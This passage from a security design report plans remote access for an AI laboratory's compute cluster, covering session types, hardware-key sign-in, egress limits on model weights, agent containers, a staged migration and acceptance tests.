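| Remote editor through a tunnel | Medium: account token | High | High | High | The vendor's relay and the account used there | Low |
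| Browser-based editor | Medium: cookie | High | High | Low | Workspace platform | Low |
| Hosted notebook | Medium: cookie | High | High | Low | Notebook hub | Low |
| Virtual desktop | Low: token for the desktop only | High, but visible | Low | Low | Gateway | Medium to high: delay and blocked pasting |
| Privileged access workstation | None | Low | Same as the session it opens | None, but the workstation takes on the session's risk | The system that manages the workstations | High: a second device and little web access |

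The risk of live-session misuse is high in every row except the last, because in the other designs the researcher types on the infected machine. A laboratory that worries mainly about this attack has to move the work to a clean device or reduce what the session can reach. Switching to another kind of editor helps little.

The browser-based editor stores no project files on the laptop, but it scores badly on bulk copying because its terminal can send any file to the browser as ordinary web traffic. The workstation may also score worse on bulk copying than a buyer expects, because a clean device doesn't limit what a dishonest researcher or a poisoned package on the cluster can copy.

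Plain SSH and a remote editor over SSH use the same connection, but the editor makes it easier for programs on the cluster to reach the laptop.

Settings can reverse these rankings. If the virtual desktop shares the laptop's drives, a browser-based editor behind a strict egress limit protects better than the desktop against both bulk copying and attacks on the laptop. A remote editor with a touch-activated hardware key leaves less for a thief to steal than a notebook with a 14-day cookie. The worst combination is probably a privileged workstation running a remote editor with default settings, since it exposes the laboratory's most trusted devices to code from the cluster.

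### A session for each group

| Group | People | Session | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research | 200 | Browser-based editor and notebooks behind one identity-aware proxy | Everyday company laptop |
| Weight work | 20 of the 200 | Plain terminal, for approved periods only | Five shared workstations in a locked room |
| Administration | 15 | Terminal and control pages on a separate network | One privileged workstation each, plus an everyday laptop |
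| Outside evaluation | 12 | Virtual desktop that reaches models only through a restricted program | Locked-down laptop on loan |

The laboratory chooses browser-based tools for ordinary research because they need no SSH key on the laptop and give the cluster no easy way to reach the laptop. Researchers who use VS Code keep nearly the same editor. Those who prefer Vim or Emacs can use a plain terminal through a bastion, with a hardware key and no port forwarding. The bastion also gives everyone another way to reach the cluster if a flaw forces the laboratory to switch off its web platform.

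One shared workstation can serve about five people who each need the weights for four hours a week, so the laboratory needs four workstations for its 20 people and keeps a fifth as a spare. The terminals in the locked room connect to machines that run reviewed code. Arenas and colleagues judged that blocking the usual file-copying commands over SSH was too unreliable, so the laboratory relies on a low egress limit around the weights instead.

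Administrators get their own accounts and their own network. NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) advises keeping routes to the management zone separate from users' routes, and having administrators use a separate, ordinary account for ordinary computing jobs. Another route, which is easy to forget, is the small management computer on each server that can restart the server or change its settings. NVIDIA allows access to these computers only through a hardened bastion.

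The administrators on duty also approve requests for weights, so malware on an everyday laptop can't complete an approval. They may not be able to judge the science, so each request must name an experiment that the research leads have already put on the week's list. An administrator who needs the weights must get approval from another one.

Outside evaluators need accounts that don't depend on the laboratory's staff directory. Alam and colleagues faced the same problem at Isambard, where most users sign in through a university. They created an "Identity Provider of Last Resort" for everyone else, including the UK government's AI Safety Institute. They also gave each project an end date, after which its members lose access. The laboratory copies both ideas. Unlike a university sign-in, a separate account keeps working after its holder leaves their employer, so the laboratory asks the evaluators'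 employers to confirm the list of names every month.

In total, the laboratory buys 32 devices. At $2,000 each and a four-year life, they cost $16,000 a year.

### Sign-in and session rules

Everyone signs in with a hardware security key. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* recommends that a session at its middle level last no more than 24 hours, or one hour without activity. At its highest level, the limits are 12 hours overall and 15 minutes without activity, and the signing key must be impossible to export.

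The laboratory limits every session to 12 hours, so one sign-in covers a working day. The idle limit is an hour for ordinary research and 15 minutes for administration and work with model weights. After an idle hour, a researcher can resume with a fingerprint, which NIST allows at its middle assurance level. Switching from an ordinary account to a weight account always requires touching the security key again.

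These limits close the connection but leave kernels and batch jobs running, so researchers lose no work. The limits are no shorter than this because, according to NIST's *Session Management*, constant requests for credentials encourage workarounds.

Single sign-on can defeat a time limit. NIST explains that the sign-in service and each application end their sessions separately. When a notebook session expires, the researcher may still be signed in to the sign-in service, which can then issue a new proof without prompting them. A 12-hour notebook session could then keep renewing for days. The laboratory's proxy therefore checks when the researcher last touched the key and refuses any sign-in older than 12 hours.

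Access tokens, which programs use to act for a signed-in researcher, can also remain valid after the session ends. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025) recommends that they last no more than an hour and warns that a service can't always cancel them sooner. The laboratory wants to cut off a stolen laptop within 15 minutes, so if the help desk takes five minutes to act, the tokens can last no more than ten. Researchers shouldn't notice the short limit because software renews the tokens in the background. Renewal stops once the sign-in service ends the session.

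### Files, packages and agents

Packages come from an internal mirror that is seven days behind the public servers, with a faster route for urgent security fixes. That delay would probably have kept out the malicious TanStack packages. For machines that hold weights, the laboratory follows Arenas and colleagues by installing software before a machine gets access to anything sensitive. The machine can use the internet during installation, but permanently loses that connection when it joins the protected network.

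Large datasets arrive through a data transfer node, a server that only moves data between outside storage and the cluster, so researchers don't need fast file channels in their own sessions. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security data centers also limit the speed of such gateways in both directions.

For ordinary research, each account can send 1 gigabyte a day out of the cluster across all routes combined, which is ample for plots, logs and the editor's traffic. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes, so one hijacked account would need 20 days to copy it out, but ten accounts would need only two. The laboratory therefore also sets an alert on the total for all accounts. The area holding the protected weights has a separate, much lower limit, and two people must approve anything that leaves it.

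Coding agents run in containers, each with its own identity and access to one project, and use a model service inside the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as potential insiders, which supports this separation. At first, the laboratory allows no agents in weight sessions or on administrators' workstations. This is inconvenient for administrators because agents are good at routine maintenance, but an agent in a container can still write a change for an administrator to review and run.

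### Moving people without stopping research

The first improvement needs no new product. On day one, the laboratory removes permission to read the weights from the 180 researchers who don't need it. The rest follows in this order:

1. Measure the present design for a month, including the time to a first running line and the number of sign-ins a day. List every route into the cluster and every credential that opens it.
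2. Move the administrators to their workstations, then close their old route.
3. Open the weight room and start the approvals.
4. Build the package mirror, the export route and the agents' containers while everyone can still use the old connections.
5. Try the browser-based tools with 20 researchers, including fast typists, people far from the cluster and a few sceptics.
6. Move the other 180 in random order, 20 a week for nine weeks. Each group keeps its old SSH access for two weeks and then loses it.
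7. Move the evaluators between two evaluations, so that nobody changes tools halfway through a test.

Administrators move first because they have the most powerful accounts and there are only 15 of them. The mirror and the export route must exist before researchers move. Otherwise the first week will produce dozens of exceptions, and some will become permanent. The random order allows a fair comparison between the groups.

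Logging has to start in the first month, and records have to be kept for at least six months. NVIDIA's minimum retention period for audit logs is 30 days. If logs were kept only that long, a review after 90 days would find records from only the last 30 days.

Batch jobs continue throughout, but the laboratory should postpone a group's move if its members are supervising a large run that week.

Alam and colleagues completed their work on Isambard in less than six months with a small team, and say it helped that they had few existing operations to support. The laboratory has 200 people with established habits, so it should allow longer. At a workshop, 45 trainees used Isambard's notebooks at once and mostly liked them, except for some who knew only traditional clusters. Alam and colleagues also found that their separate zones could confuse people. The laboratory can reduce this confusion by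 publishing one page that tells each group where to connect. It should also test the proxy with 200 simultaneous sign-ins before the first busy Monday.

### Acceptance checks

The checks below test sessions as people use them. The laboratory runs these checks on test accounts before the first group moves, and again after any major change.

| Check | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Copy every cookie, token and SSH file from a test laptop to another machine and try each service | Every service refuses them within ten minutes |
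| Try to send a 10-gigabyte file out by clipboard, download, forwarded port, tunnel and code upload | No more than 1 gigabyte leaves by all routes together, and an alert arrives within 15 minutes; nothing leaves from a weight or evaluator session |
| Report a laptop stolen, without warning, at night | Within 15 minutes, every open connection closes, new sign-ins fail and the account's agents stop |
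| Leave an editor and a notebook open for more than 12 hours | Neither works again until the researcher touches the security key |
| Keep a program running on the weights after the approved period ends | The program can no longer read them |
| Give a new researcher a laptop and a short test job | The first output appears within four hours, not counting the scheduler's queue, without an exception or a borrowed account |
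| Switch off the web platform for an hour during the day | Running jobs continue, and ten researchers reach the cluster through the bastion within 30 minutes |

The copied-token check can give a false pass if the tester copies only the newest cookie. Device binding makes that cookie expire quickly, but Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* explains that when, for example, the security chip is busy, Chrome falls back to a long-lived cookie if the website has left one in place. A thief could use that older cookie on another machine, so the tester should delete the short-lived cookie from the copy and try again with the rest.

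The tester should also repeat the check on several laptops. TechSpot's *Chrome's new security feature could make stolen session cookies virtually useless* reports that Chrome supports device binding on Windows and macOS only for some users, so two laptops that look identical may give different results. Where binding is missing, the proxy needs another check tied to the laptop's security chip.

Random data works best for the large file, because compression can make an ordinary file much smaller in transit. The tester should try all the routes on the same day. If each route has its own 1-gigabyte limit, five routes together let out 5 gigabytes, and a tester who tries one route a day won't notice.

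The theft report tests people as well as software. The test account should have an open editor, a terminal, a notebook, an agent at work and a job in the queue. Ending a session may leave some of these running. According to STIGViewer, which reproduces NIST's catalogue of security controls, session termination does not end processes that the user created to continue afterward. The security team therefore needs a list of what the account still has running. The team should stop the agents and hold the queued jobs immediately, but it can inspect a long training run before deciding whether to kill it.

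Someone also has to be available at any hour to cut off access. At Isambard, people outside the cluster's own team can operate the "kill switch" without waiting for its staff to respond. The laboratory could let its night security desk disconnect a single account, and let only the on-call administrators disconnect everyone.

The expired-approval check matters because Linux normally checks a file's permissions when a program opens it. A program that opened the weights at 1:59 may keep reading them after approval ends at 2:00. To pass the check, the laboratory has to end the program or disconnect the storage when approval expires.

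The new researcher's test is the only one in the table that measures ordinary convenience. Watching it in person is useful because each question the researcher asks a colleague reveals something the instructions leave out. If the colleague responds by lending a key, the design has also failed on security.

### Signs of failure after 90 days

The laboratory holds a review ninety days after the last group moves, when its members have settled into new habits. The draft overlay suggests reviewing the access zone's functions about once a quarter, so the laboratory can combine the two.

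The easiest sign to measure is a rising number of exceptions. A drop from ten in the first month to three in the third suggests ordinary early problems. If the number rises from ten to 25, the design doesn't fit the work. The laboratory should also check how old the exceptions are, because one that has passed its end date unnoticed has in practice become part of the design.

Unapproved tunnels need a faster response. Because the laboratory bans them, the security team should call the researcher who owns the account the same day, and assume an intruder until the researcher confirms opening the tunnel. If the researcher did open it, the team should ask what the approved session couldn't do. It should not punish an honest answer, because that would make other researchers who open tunnels harder to find.

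Long-lived tokens tend to build up around automation. NVIDIA requires clouds to support long-lived credentials for outside services that need them, so even a well-built platform will have some. The laboratory should list every credential with its age, owner and last use. It should investigate any session token that has stayed valid for more than 12 hours, and cancel any service credential that has no owner. It will often find a scheduled script running on a researcher's personal token, and should give that script its own account.

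Work moving to unmanaged machines is the hardest sign to see, because it leaves few traces on the cluster. Comparing code changes with workspace sessions can reveal it. If a researcher submits 2,000 lines on a day without a session, a person or a program wrote them elsewhere. Other clues are expense claims for rented GPUs or personal AI subscriptions, and a team that uses the cluster less but produces as many results as before. None of these proves a breach of the rules.

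The laboratory should decide in advance when to pause the move. One reasonable rule is to pause if the groups that have switched take twice as long to get a first line of code running as the groups still waiting, or complete noticeably fewer experiments. The administrators' workstations and the weight room stay in place during a pause, since they protect the most valuable access and affect only 35 people. The remaining researchers keep their old SSH connections, without access to the weights, until the laboratory has fixed the problem.
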